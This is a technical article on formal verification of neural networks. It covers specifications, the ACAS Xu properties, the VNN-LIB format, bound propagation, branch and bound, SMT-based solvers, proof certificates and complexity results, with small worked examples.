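# Formal verification of neural network outputs against logical specifications

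## What it means to verify a neural network against a property

Formally verifying a neural network means using mathematical proof to determine whether its outputs satisfy a stated property for every input in a given set. The property, or specification, is a statement in a formal language, conventionally written φ. For example, the requirement "The collision-avoidance network never reports a clear path when another aircraft is close and dead ahead" becomes a specification once numbers replace "close" and "dead ahead". A program called a verifier then tries to determine whether the network satisfies the specification.

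Interest in such proofs comes from safety-critical uses such as aircraft and cars, where a network that behaves well on its training data may still react badly to a slightly different input. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote that the dedicated verifiers of the time could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Their own verifier, also called Reluplex, handled networks of 300 units.

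### A trained network as a fixed function

Once training has set its weights, a feed-forward network is a mathematical function that always gives the same output for the same input. It computes the output through a sequence of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. The most important activation function in verification is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a ReLU network, every layer uses either ReLU or, usually at the output, no activation function.

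Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network small enough to read, with two inputs, three hidden units and one output:

N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first adds the difference whenever x₁ is larger, so the network computes the maximum of its inputs. Bollig then keeps the structure and changes the weights:

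N′(x₁, x₂) = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

This network gives 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). Each output is close to the larger input, but for (100, 0) the network gives 107.9. Real networks have thousands or millions of weights, and nobody can find such errors by reading the weights.

### The question and its negation

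A typical specification has two parts, which Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, call the pre-condition and the post-condition. The first, P, picks out a set of inputs. The second, Q, marks the acceptable outputs. The verification question is whether

for every x: if P(x), then Q(N(x)).

The inputs normally form a continuous region with infinitely many points, so no program can try them all. Solvers therefore negate the property and search for a counterexample, an input x such that P(x) holds and Q(N(x)) fails. The property is true if no such x exists. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) states the problem in this form from the start, with an input condition and an *unsafe* output condition, so the property is false if some input meets both.

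The negated form suits existing solvers, which look for values that satisfy a list of constraints. A ReLU unit with weighted sum z and output y can be written as the constraint that either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z. Combining these constraints for all units expresses the whole network as a formula of linear real arithmetic, the logic of weighted sums and inequalities over the real numbers. Bollig shows that the verification problem for ReLU networks is decidable, because an algorithm can decide any formula of that logic. The next section explains how solvers avoid working through every combination of cases.

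### One property of a collision-avoidance system

The field's best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises the aircraft carrying it (the "ownship") whether to turn away from another aircraft (the "intruder"). Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware. Neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes can replace the table. Katz and colleagues verified an early prototype of those networks.

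Seven quantities describe an encounter. Two of them, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, take only 5 and 9 values, and each combination has its own network, which makes 45. Each network then has five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder, in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, in radians
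- v_own, the ownship's speed, in feet per second
- v_int, the intruder's speed, in feet per second

It also has five outputs, one score for each possible advisory: clear of conflict (COC), weak left (WL), weak right (WR), strong left (SL) and strong right (SR). A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. In words, φ3 requires that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship, the score for clear of conflict is not the lowest. In symbols, for every input,

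if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 and −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 and ψ ≥ 3.10 and v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then y_COC > min(y_WL, y_WR, y_SL, y_SR).

In φ3, "directly ahead" means within about 3.4 degrees of the nose. At these speeds the aircraft would close the horizontal gap in under a second. Since ψ runs from −π to π, the condition ψ ≥ 3.10 covers headings up to about 2.4 degrees to one side of exactly opposite, but excludes the mirror-image headings near −π. A proof of φ3 covers only this region. A later section discusses whether it is the right region.

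To check φ3, the solver searches for an input that meets the property's input conditions and makes y_COC less than or equal to each of the other four scores. Katz and colleagues ran this search on 42 of the 45 networks. They left out the three for encounters where the previous advisory was clear of conflict and loss of vertical separation was at least 60 seconds away, presumably because flying straight on can be correct there. The search found no such input in any of the 42.

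### Proved, violated, unknown

A verifier returns "proved" when its search has excluded every possible counterexample. Solvers usually print this verdict as "unsat", because no input satisfies the negated property. "Violated", printed as "sat", comes with a counterexample. For example, property φ8 requires the network to output either clear of conflict or "weak left" when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". Reluplex found an input that violates this property on the one network that φ8 covers.

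"Unknown" means the verifier stopped without an answer or ran out of time, and carries no information about the network. For example, Reluplex timed out on φ7, which forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large. Eight years later, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, ran several newer verifiers on the same property. Most also timed out, but nnenum found a counterexample in 119 seconds.

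Testing gives a weaker answer than verification. Before the neural version, certification work on the collision-avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, because any finite number of simulations leaves gaps between the sampled points. A test can reveal a violation, as the input (100, 0) did above, but passing every test does not prove that no violation exists. This limit remains even when the samples are chosen carefully. The tool SobolBox spreads its samples evenly through the input region and refines the most extreme ones, and its developer still describes its "unsat" answers as high-confidence but unsound.

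Monitoring covers even less, since a monitor checks only whether a single run satisfied the property, and the result does not apply to any other run. The monitor reads the run's trace, which is the recorded sequence of values or events. It needs no access to the weights and works for systems far too large to verify. Monitors usually check properties that unfold over time, expressed in logics with operators such as "always" and "eventually".

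### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it reports the property as either proved or disproved for every instance it accepts. Neither guarantee is much use alone, because a program that always reports "unknown" is sound and one that always reports "proved" is complete.

Many tools give up completeness for speed. They compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains all the outputs the network can produce and possibly others. If every output in this set is acceptable, so are the real outputs, and the proof is sound. If some are unacceptable, the network may never produce them, so the tool has to refine the approximation or return "unknown".

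Katz and colleagues proved that the Reluplex procedure is sound and complete, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Their program used floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 pivot steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues wrote that this increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee soundness. Completeness also has a practical limit, because the procedure may need more time than is available.

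Verifiers are also software, and they contain bugs. In the CAISAR experiments, the verifier Marabou reported φ10 as proved, while its own Python interface reported a counterexample to it. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, penalises wrong answers heavily. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a correct "holds" or "violated" earned 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. When tools disagreed, any tool reporting a violation had to supply a counterexample, and the organisers ran the network on it. One benchmark consisted entirely of false properties with well-hidden counterexamples, so any reported proof probably exposed a bug.

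### Local robustness

ACAS Xu is unusual in that its inputs have physical meanings, so an engineer can say what the output should be in a whole region. Image classifiers offer no such foothold. As Bollig points out, it is extremely hard to write down when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could do so would probably not need the network. Most verification research has therefore used a property that avoids the difficulty. Local robustness requires a classifier's answer to stay the same for all inputs within a small distance ε of a given input x:

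for every x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x).

In a VNN-COMP benchmark for small vision transformers, ε is 1/255, which lets every colour value in the image shift by one step on the usual 256-step scale. The negated property is that some other class scores at least as high as the original one somewhere in this region. Because the property is local, a proof for one photograph does not apply to another. A classifier can also be robust around a photograph that it misclassifies.

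### How authors write properties for tools

Verifiers need a common file format. Since 2021 VNN-COMP has used ONNX, a widespread format for trained networks, together with VNN-LIB, a language for specifications that borrows the syntax of general-purpose logic solvers. In VNN-LIB 1.0 the variables beginning with X are the network's inputs and those beginning with Y its outputs. The file describes the counterexample, so the property holds if no input satisfies it. Property φ3 comes out roughly as follows, with Y0 as the score for clear of conflict:

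```
(assert (and (>= X0 1500.0) (<= X0 1800.0)))
(assert (and (>= X1 -0.06) (<= X1 0.06)))
(assert (>= X2 3.10))
(assert (>= X3 980.0))
(assert (>= X4 960.0))
(assert (and (<= Y0 Y1) (<= Y0 Y2) (<= Y0 Y3) (<= Y0 Y4)))
```

The actual files are harder to read because the networks take rescaled inputs. Alberti and colleagues note that normalised values replace the feet and radians of the original property, so a reader can no longer compare the file directly with what the engineer wrote. Mistakes happen even without rescaling. Demarchi and colleagues illustrate the format with a cruise-control network, but their formula and the sentence explaining it describe two different properties. The formula requires the output acceleration to lie between −3 and 1, while the sentence gives the range as −1 to 3.

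*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists the weaknesses of the standard's first version. That version had no formal syntax, and solvers had adopted incompatible variants. It allowed only one network, with one input and one output. It had no way to specify the kind of numbers used, and no formal semantics to define exactly what mathematical problem a file poses. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the replacement in December 2025.

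Version 2.0 lets a query name several networks, or the same network twice. Naming a network twice helps with properties that compare two of its runs, such as monotonicity (a larger input never gives a smaller output). A query can also constrain values in hidden layers. Every variable has a declared type, such as 32-bit floating point. Choosing the type "real" lets the solver ignore rounding, but the answer may then be unsound for the network as it actually runs. Roy and colleagues defined the semantics formally and encoded the standard in Agda, a proof assistant, to check its consistency.

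The assertions remain quantifier-free. They combine comparisons and arithmetic with "and" and "or", and a single "there exists" applies to the whole query. The language therefore cannot express properties that alternate "for every" with "there exists", such as that every possible output arises from some input. It also has no temporal operators, so a user cannot directly require that a warning be followed by a turn within ten seconds.

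### Building the condition into the network

When VNN-LIB cannot express a condition, benchmark designers often build the condition into the network. Kaulen and colleagues describe a network that predicts how to run a power grid. Its predictions should satisfy physical constraints, such as power balance at each node, but these constraints involve sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB lacks. The benchmark therefore adds a component to the network that computes how much the predictions violate each constraint. The specification then only has to require that these violations stay below a threshold.

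The benchmark LinearizeNN does something similar for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. Its property requires the steering output to stay within a margin of a linear formula in the inputs, so the output condition has to mention the inputs. LinearizeNN treats this as beyond VNN-LIB and adds a connection that carries the inputs straight to the output, followed by a layer that computes the linear formula. These additions should no longer be necessary, because the grammar of VNN-LIB 2.0 allows inputs and outputs in the same inequality, though it still lacks sines and cosines.

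CAISAR automates the technique. Its users write properties in a richer language than VNN-LIB, and the platform converts what VNN-LIB cannot express into extra network operations. Properties of ACAS Xu can then be written in physical units, with the rescaling done inside the network, but the extra operations slow verification. Alberti and colleagues found that the verifier PyRAT proved six of the ten properties in their normalised form and only two in physical units, timing out on the rest. The proof is also harder to trust, because the verifier checks a modified network and not the file that will run on the aircraft. An error in the added operations can make the proof meaningless even if the verifier works perfectly.

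## How a verifier proves a property for every input in a range

A verifier covers infinitely many inputs by computing with sets of values instead of single values. Most current tools first bound the output over a region of inputs, which is fast but imprecise. If the bound does not show whether the property holds, they divide the problem and repeat the process on each part. The main families of tools differ in how they represent the sets and in what they divide.

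The following network is small enough to verify by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1.

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₁ = ReLU(z₁)

z₂ = x₁ − x₂, h₂ = ReLU(z₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

The property is y ≤ 2.5. It is true, because y never exceeds 2.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation starts from a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each input and computes limits for every unit, layer by layer. For a weighted sum with weights wᵢ and bias b, the upper limit is

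Σ (max(wᵢ, 0)·uᵢ + min(wᵢ, 0)·lᵢ) + b,

and swapping uᵢ and lᵢ gives the lower limit. ReLU never decreases, so the method simply applies it to both limits. In the example, z₁ and z₂ lie in [−2, 2], h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 2], and y lies in [0, 4]. Since 4 is more than 2.5, the result proves nothing.

The hidden unit h₁ reaches 2 at the input (1, 1) and h₂ reaches 2 at (1, −1), but no input maximises both. Adding their intervals introduces an error because it treats the units as independent, although both depend on x₂. In a deep network such errors grow from layer to layer.

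The method takes little enough computation to remain in use. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list a new verifier, Agate, that uses interval bounds and makes up for their looseness by cutting the input region into smaller boxes. In the example, cutting x₂ into four strips is enough. When x₂ lies in [0, 0.5], z₁ is at most 1.5 and z₂ at most 1, so y is at most 2.5, and the other three strips give the same bound. The computation needed rises steeply with the number of inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into four pieces gives 1,024 boxes, and a small colour image has 3,072 inputs.

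### Linear relaxation of ReLU

CROWN, published in 2018, bounds each unit by linear functions of the inputs, which preserve the dependence on x₂ that intervals lose. The difficulty is ReLU, which bends at zero. If a unit's sum z is never negative, ReLU changes nothing, and if z is never positive, the output is 0. Only an unstable unit, whose sum can have either sign, needs an approximation. When z ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, two straight lines enclose the function:

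αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

In the example l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is (z + 2)/2. Adding the lines for the two units gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, and the bound falls from 4 to 3. The remaining error is the gap between the line and the real function. At (1, 0), both sums are 1, so each unit outputs 1, but the upper line gives 1.5.

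For deeper networks, CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each unit with its line until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function Ax + c, which is easy to maximise over a box. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) shows that for a box with centre x̂ and half-widths ε, the upper bound is Ax̂ + |A|ε + c, which here is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. CROWN needs l and u for each hidden unit to draw that unit's lines, so loose bounds in early layers also weaken the later ones.

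Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so a tool can search for the values that give the tightest result. α-CROWN does this by gradient ascent. In the example, α does not affect the upper bound, because both units have positive weight in y and only their upper lines matter, but it would for y = h₁ − h₂. Current implementations also handle sigmoid, tanh, trigonometric functions and the components of transformers.

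### Branch and bound

Linear bounds are sound but incomplete, so they can fail to prove a property that holds. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) measures this shortfall using the smallest margin by which the over-approximation meets the specification. A positive margin proves that the network meets the specification for every input in the range.

In the example, the margin is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 with intervals and −0.5 with linear relaxation. When the margin is negative, the verifier has neither proved nor disproved the property.

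Branch and bound makes the method complete. The verifier picks an unstable unit and creates two subproblems, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0. Neither needs an approximation for that unit. Splitting first on z₁ gives:

- If z₁ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and y = h₂ ≤ 2, which proves the property here.
- If z₁ ≥ 0, then y = x₁ + x₂ + h₂. The upper line for h₂ gives y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3, so the verifier also splits on z₂.
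  - If z₂ ≥ 0, then y = 2x₁ ≤ 2.
  - If z₂ ≤ 0, then y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.

The three undivided cases, the leaves of the search tree, cover all inputs, and y ≤ 2 holds in each. The first leaf covers two of the four sign combinations, so the verifier doesn't need to check them separately. Reducing the number of checks matters because n unstable units have up to 2ⁿ combinations. According to *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), verifiers recompute bounds after splitting to limit the growth of the tree.

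Tools can also split the input region, as in the four strips above. They usually do this when a network has few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks with five, and split on units instead when the input is an image.

A split also excludes inputs, but ordinary bound propagation treats each unit separately and ignores this. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes how β-CROWN (2021) uses this information. Suppose another unit computes 2x₁ + x₂, which can reach 3 in the full box. In the branch where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, subtracting β(x₁ + x₂) for any β ≥ 0 never lowers the value, so an upper bound on the new expression is also an upper bound on the old one. With β = 1, the new expression is x₁, and the bound drops from 3 to 1. β-CROWN optimises the β multipliers together with α.

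If the property is instead y ≤ 1.5, the bound of 2 no longer proves it in any leaf. In the leaf where both sums are at least 0, y equals 2x₁ exactly and is largest at x₁ = 1. The input (1, 0) is in this leaf, and running the network on it gives h₁ = h₂ = 1 and y = 2, so the verifier returns (1, 0) as a counterexample and stops. Many tools look for counterexamples first, by sampling or by following the network's gradient, and attempt a proof only if they find none.

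### SMT solvers and learned clauses

Reluplex, the 2017 verifier of Katz and colleagues, instead builds on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). An SMT solver combines a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for a mathematical theory, in this case linear arithmetic. Reluplex looks for values that satisfy both the network's equations and the negated property, y > 2.5.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic loop. The verifier first sets aside the ReLU constraints, keeps linear facts such as h₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ ≥ z₁, where z₁ is a ReLU's input and h₁ is its output, and calls a linear programming (LP) solver. If the linear constraints have no solution, neither does the full problem. If the LP solver finds a solution that also satisfies the ReLU constraints, it is a counterexample. Otherwise, the verifier splits on one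 ReLU and repeats the process for each of the two cases.

In the example, the LP solver might return x₁ = x₂ = 0 with h₁ = h₂ = 2 and y = 4. This satisfies the linear constraints, but ReLU(0) is 0, not 2, so the verifier has to split, which gives the same three leaves as before. Reluplex tried to repair such mismatches before splitting. Its successor, Marabou, added bound propagation and parallel search. Once every ReLU has a fixed phase, the linear constraints describe the network exactly, so this method takes more time but loses no precision.

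Modern solvers also record why a branch failed. This technique, conflict-driven clause learning, comes from SAT solvers, which determine whether a formula of true-or-false variables can be satisfied. In the leaf with z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, for example, h₂ = 0 and h₁ never exceeds 2, so y cannot exceed 2.5. This argument does not depend on z₁ ≥ 0, so the solver can record that any counterexample must have z₂ > 0. That also rules out z₂ ≤ 0 in the other z₁ branch.

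In a large network, one short clause can exclude a vast number of activation patterns. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced the verifier NeuralSAT, reports clauses averaging 16 conditions for a network with 62,464 neurons. A clause of that length can exclude up to 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ patterns, but this overstates the saving because a solver with good bounds would never visit most of them. On one query in *DeepCDCL* (2024), Marabou explored 179 states, while the clause-learning solver explored 17.

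The newest solver of this kind, *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), combines Marabou with the SAT solver CaDiCaL. When Marabou refutes a branch, PICID traces the bounds used in the proof back to the splits that produced them and builds the clause from those splits alone. For speed, NeuralSAT instead pairs clause learning with over-approximation on a GPU. SMT solvers and bound-propagation tools have therefore become less distinct.

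### Zonotopes and star sets

Reachability tools pass a geometric set through the network and check whether the resulting output set touches the unsafe region. One such set, the zonotope, contains every point formed by adding to a centre several fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. The tool can compute the effect of a layer's weighted sums on a zonotope exactly. At an unstable ReLU, it encloses the function between two parallel lines and adds a new coefficient for the error.

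In the example, let x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂. The parallel lines are z/2 and z/2 + 1, so

h₁ = (e₁ + e₂)/2 + 1/2 + e₃/2

h₂ = (e₁ − e₂)/2 + 1/2 + e₄/2

y = e₁ + 1 + e₃/2 + e₄/2.

The output range is [−1, 3]. The upper bound is the same as with linear relaxation, but the lower bound is looser than the 0 from plain intervals, because the parallel lines allow negative values that ReLU never produces.

The verifiers PyRAT and CORA both use zonotopes, whose shared coefficients preserve relations between units. PyRAT's developers also use these coefficients to relate several networks or inputs in VNN-LIB 2.0 queries. CORA also works backward from the outputs, repeatedly enclosing the inputs that might still be unsafe and discarding the rest.

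Star sets, which date from 2019, add linear constraints on the coefficients. These constraints allow exact analysis because the tool can cut a star in two at each unstable ReLU. The example produces four stars, on which y equals 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 0. Branch and bound needed only three leaves because it stops as soon as a bound is good enough, whereas exact reachability computes the whole output set. The extra work is useful when a property fails. For y ≤ 1.5, the first star shows that every input with x₁ > 0.75 and |x₂| ≤ x₁ is a counterexample.

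The number of stars can double at every unstable unit. To avoid this, a tool can keep a single star and constrain each new value by h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ (z + 2)/2, which gives y the range [0, 3] in the example. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, searches for counterexamples first, then tries increasingly precise approximations, and uses exact stars last. Its developers have released a Python successor, n2v.

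### Why the leading tools use GPUs with branch and bound

Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools of 2026, as in the previous year, combined linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. Much of their success comes from how well this method suits the hardware. Propagating linear bounds is mostly matrix multiplication, and the subproblems are independent, so a GPU can process large batches of them together. LP solvers are much harder to run in batches on a GPU. When Zhou and colleagues put the commercial solver Gurobi into their verifier and limited it to ten iterations, it took 2.47 seconds per round, while their GPU routine took 0.0028 seconds and reached similar accuracy.

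A fast, loose bound is therefore often the better choice, since the verifier can make up for the looseness by splitting more. Bounds without splitting prove far fewer properties. In the 2026 competition, SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that searches for counterexamples and then applies CROWN and α-CROWN, proved 544 properties. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound, proved 1,982. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting.

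Tools from other traditions have moved towards the same design. PyRAT ran on a CPU machine in the 2025 competition and on a GPU machine in 2026, when ten of the 13 tools used one. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It includes zonotopes, star sets and integer programming, along with α-CROWN-style optimisation and a GPU branch-and-bound solver.

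### Cutting planes, clipping and reused conflicts

Recent work mostly tries to reduce the number of subproblems. One way is to add cutting planes, inequalities that hold for the real network but exclude some of the impossible values the relaxation allows. In the example, the relaxation allows h₁ = h₂ = 1.5 at (1, 0). The inequality h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 rules this out. It holds with equality at the four corners of the input square, and y is convex, so it holds everywhere between them. Adding it lowers the bound from 3 to 2 without a split. GCP-CROWN can take such cuts from an integer-programming solver, and its successor BICCOS derives them during branch and bound.

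Clip-and-Verify, now part of α,β-CROWN, uses bounds the verifier has already computed to shrink the region it still has to check. The relaxation gave y ≤ x₁ + 2, which is too weak for the whole region but proves the property wherever x₁ ≤ 0.5. The verifier can discard that part and bound only the rest. For x₁ in [0.5, 1], both sums range from −0.5 to 2, so the upper line becomes 0.8z + 0.4. Adding the two lines gives y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4, which completes the proof without splitting.

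This faster form, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box. It does not tighten the bound on the unit 2x₁ + x₂ in the branch x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, because both inputs can still take every value from −1 to 1. Complete clipping applies the constraint directly to the hidden unit, using multipliers as β-CROWN does for the output, and finds the upper bound of 1. With a single constraint, it finds the best multiplier by sorting a list of candidate values, without an LP solver.

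On a benchmark about the stability of neural controllers, Zhou and colleagues used complete clipping to reduce the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds. On another benchmark, nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but nearly doubled the time, while relaxed clipping saved time. The gains also depend on the network. On the small oval22 benchmark, β-CROWN verified 20 properties by itself, 22 with clipping and 25 with BICCOS. On the larger CIFAR-100 networks, clipping helped more, raising the count from 119 to 126, while BICCOS raised it to 121. Combining clipping with BICCOS verified the most properties in both cases, 27 on oval22 and 131 on CIFAR-100.

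A third way to save work is to reuse learned conflicts from one query to the next. Engineers often run a series of similar queries, for example to find the largest ε at which a classifier is still robust around an image. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) proves that a conflict remains valid if the new query uses the same network and its input set and unsafe output set are subsets of those in the old query.

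For y ≤ 2.5, the solver derived that any counterexample must have z₂ > 0. This remains true if the input ranges shrink to [−0.5, 0.5]. It fails for y ≤ 1.5, whose unsafe set is larger. The input (0.9, 1) gives y = 1.9, so it is a counterexample with z₂ < 0. Elsaleh and colleagues implemented the method in Marabou and measured speedups of up to 1.9 times.

### Proofs that a small program can check

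A counterexample is easy to confirm, but a "proved" verdict is reliable only if the verifier, a complex program, searched correctly, and verifying that program is usually impractical. Some tools therefore output a proof, or certificate, that a separate and much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that only the checker then needs verifying.

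*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced such proofs for Marabou. The proof has the same tree structure as the search. At each split, the checker confirms that the two cases cover everything. Each leaf contains a list of multipliers, based on Farkas' lemma, which states that linear constraints have no solution exactly when some weighted combination of them gives an obvious contradiction. The leaf where both sums are at least 0 has these equations:

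y − h₁ − h₂ = 0

h₁ − x₁ − x₂ = 0

h₂ − x₁ + x₂ = 0

The certificate is the vector (1, 1, 1), so the checker adds the three equations together and gets y − 2x₁ = 0. A counterexample needs y > 2.5, and x₁ is at most 1, so y − 2x₁ would have to exceed 0.5. That contradicts the equation, so the leaf contains no counterexample.

Finding the multipliers takes an LP solver, but checking them takes only multiplication, addition and comparison. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that checking time grows linearly with the size of the constraints and numbers. A checker can also use exact fractions, so the solver's rounding errors cannot make the checker accept a false proof.

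The other two leaves rely on the bounds h₁ ≤ 2 and h₂ ≤ 2. These follow from the ReLU constraints and not from linear arithmetic alone, so the proof has to justify them separately, as lemmas. Marabou stores many lemmas that it never uses, which makes the proofs very large. Isac and colleagues removed the unnecessary lemmas and made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, but verification took 7% to 20% longer.

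The checker must also be trustworthy. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker for Marabou's proofs. The checker is written in Imandra, a language that supports proofs about programs, but it does not support some basic optimisations, which restricts it to small networks. PICID instead writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, and the independent program Carcara checks them. In tests, more than 99% of PICID's proofs passed. PICID gave one wrong "unsat" verdict, and the proof made it possible to identify steps that could have caused the error. The proofs do not cover PICID's preprocessing of the network, so a mistake there could go unnoticed.

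Certificates still lag behind the fastest verifiers. NeuralSAT can produce compact proofs, but its checker uses floating-point arithmetic. *TorchLean* (2026) brings bound propagation into the proof assistant Lean, where a checker recomputes interval and CROWN bounds and accepts a certificate only if they match. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose a way to produce proofs for tools such as CORA that merge similar neurons to obtain a smaller network. This requires one proof that the property holds for the smaller network and another that the smaller network over-approximates the original, but they have not yet evaluated the method. VNN-COMP does not require certificates, though its organisers describe mandatory "unsat" proofs as a longer-term goal.

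## How large a network can be verified, and why the cost grows

Every method in the previous section may have to split on one unstable unit after another, and n such units allow up to 2ⁿ cases. Better bounds and learned clauses avoid most of these cases on many networks, but probably no method can do so on every network. Katz and colleagues proved in their Reluplex paper that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete.

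A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if a program can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Deciding whether a property has a counterexample is in NP, since checking a counterexample takes one run of the network. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A fast algorithm for any of them would give fast algorithms for all of NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

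### A logic puzzle written as a network

One usually proves a problem NP-complete by rewriting a known NP-complete problem, in this case 3-SAT, as an instance of it. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each made of three true-or-false variables or their negations, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set so that every clause is true.

The SAT ReLU benchmark in VNN-COMP consists of random 3-SAT formulas written as networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, a formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v units, and two outputs. The following weights fit that design.

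Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" gets one hidden unit:

h = ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃) = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

This unit outputs 1 if all three parts of the clause are false and 0 otherwise. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of the clause units' outputs, so it equals 1 only if every clause is true.

The inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, however, and fractions break the encoding. If every input is ½, the three parts of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause unit outputs 0 and y₁ equals 1 whatever the formula says. The other 2v units prevent this. Each variable gets two of them, combined as

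ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½).

This expression is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output, y₂, is the sum of this expression over all variables, so the condition y₂ ≤ 0 forces every input to be 0 or 1.

The verifier now has to find an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, or prove that there is none. Such an input exists exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. A verifier that could answer every such question quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. The argument needs only one hidden layer, so the difficulty does not come from depth.

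To prove a formula with v variables unsatisfiable, a verifier has to exclude all 2ᵛ assignments, and nobody knows how to keep such proofs short in general. In the 2026 competition, the verifiers NNV and n2v found a counterexample for each of the 50 satisfiable formulas but proved none of the 50 unsatisfiable ones. Four other tools, including α,β-CROWN, settled all 100, although the formulas have up to 100 variables and the networks up to 700 hidden units. NP-completeness concerns the worst case among networks of a given size, so a particular network may be much easier to verify.

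### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries hidden values from each step to the next. Bollig covers the emptiness problem, which is to decide whether such a network accepts any input sequence. This problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every network.

The usual proof that no algorithm can verify all recurrent networks relies on storing an unlimited amount of data in the binary digits of a single hidden value. Replacing the hidden value s with (s + b)/2 puts the bit b in front of the digits already there, as on a stack. With two such stacks, a network can imitate any computer program, and no algorithm can predict in general what programs do. The proof needs unlimited precision and sequences of unlimited length. If the length is fixed, the recurrent network unrolls into an ordinary feed-forward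 one, and verification is NP-complete for ReLU units. If the precision is fixed, the hidden values have finitely many combinations, so an algorithm could in principle check them all, although a hundred 32-bit values have 2³²⁰⁰ combinations.

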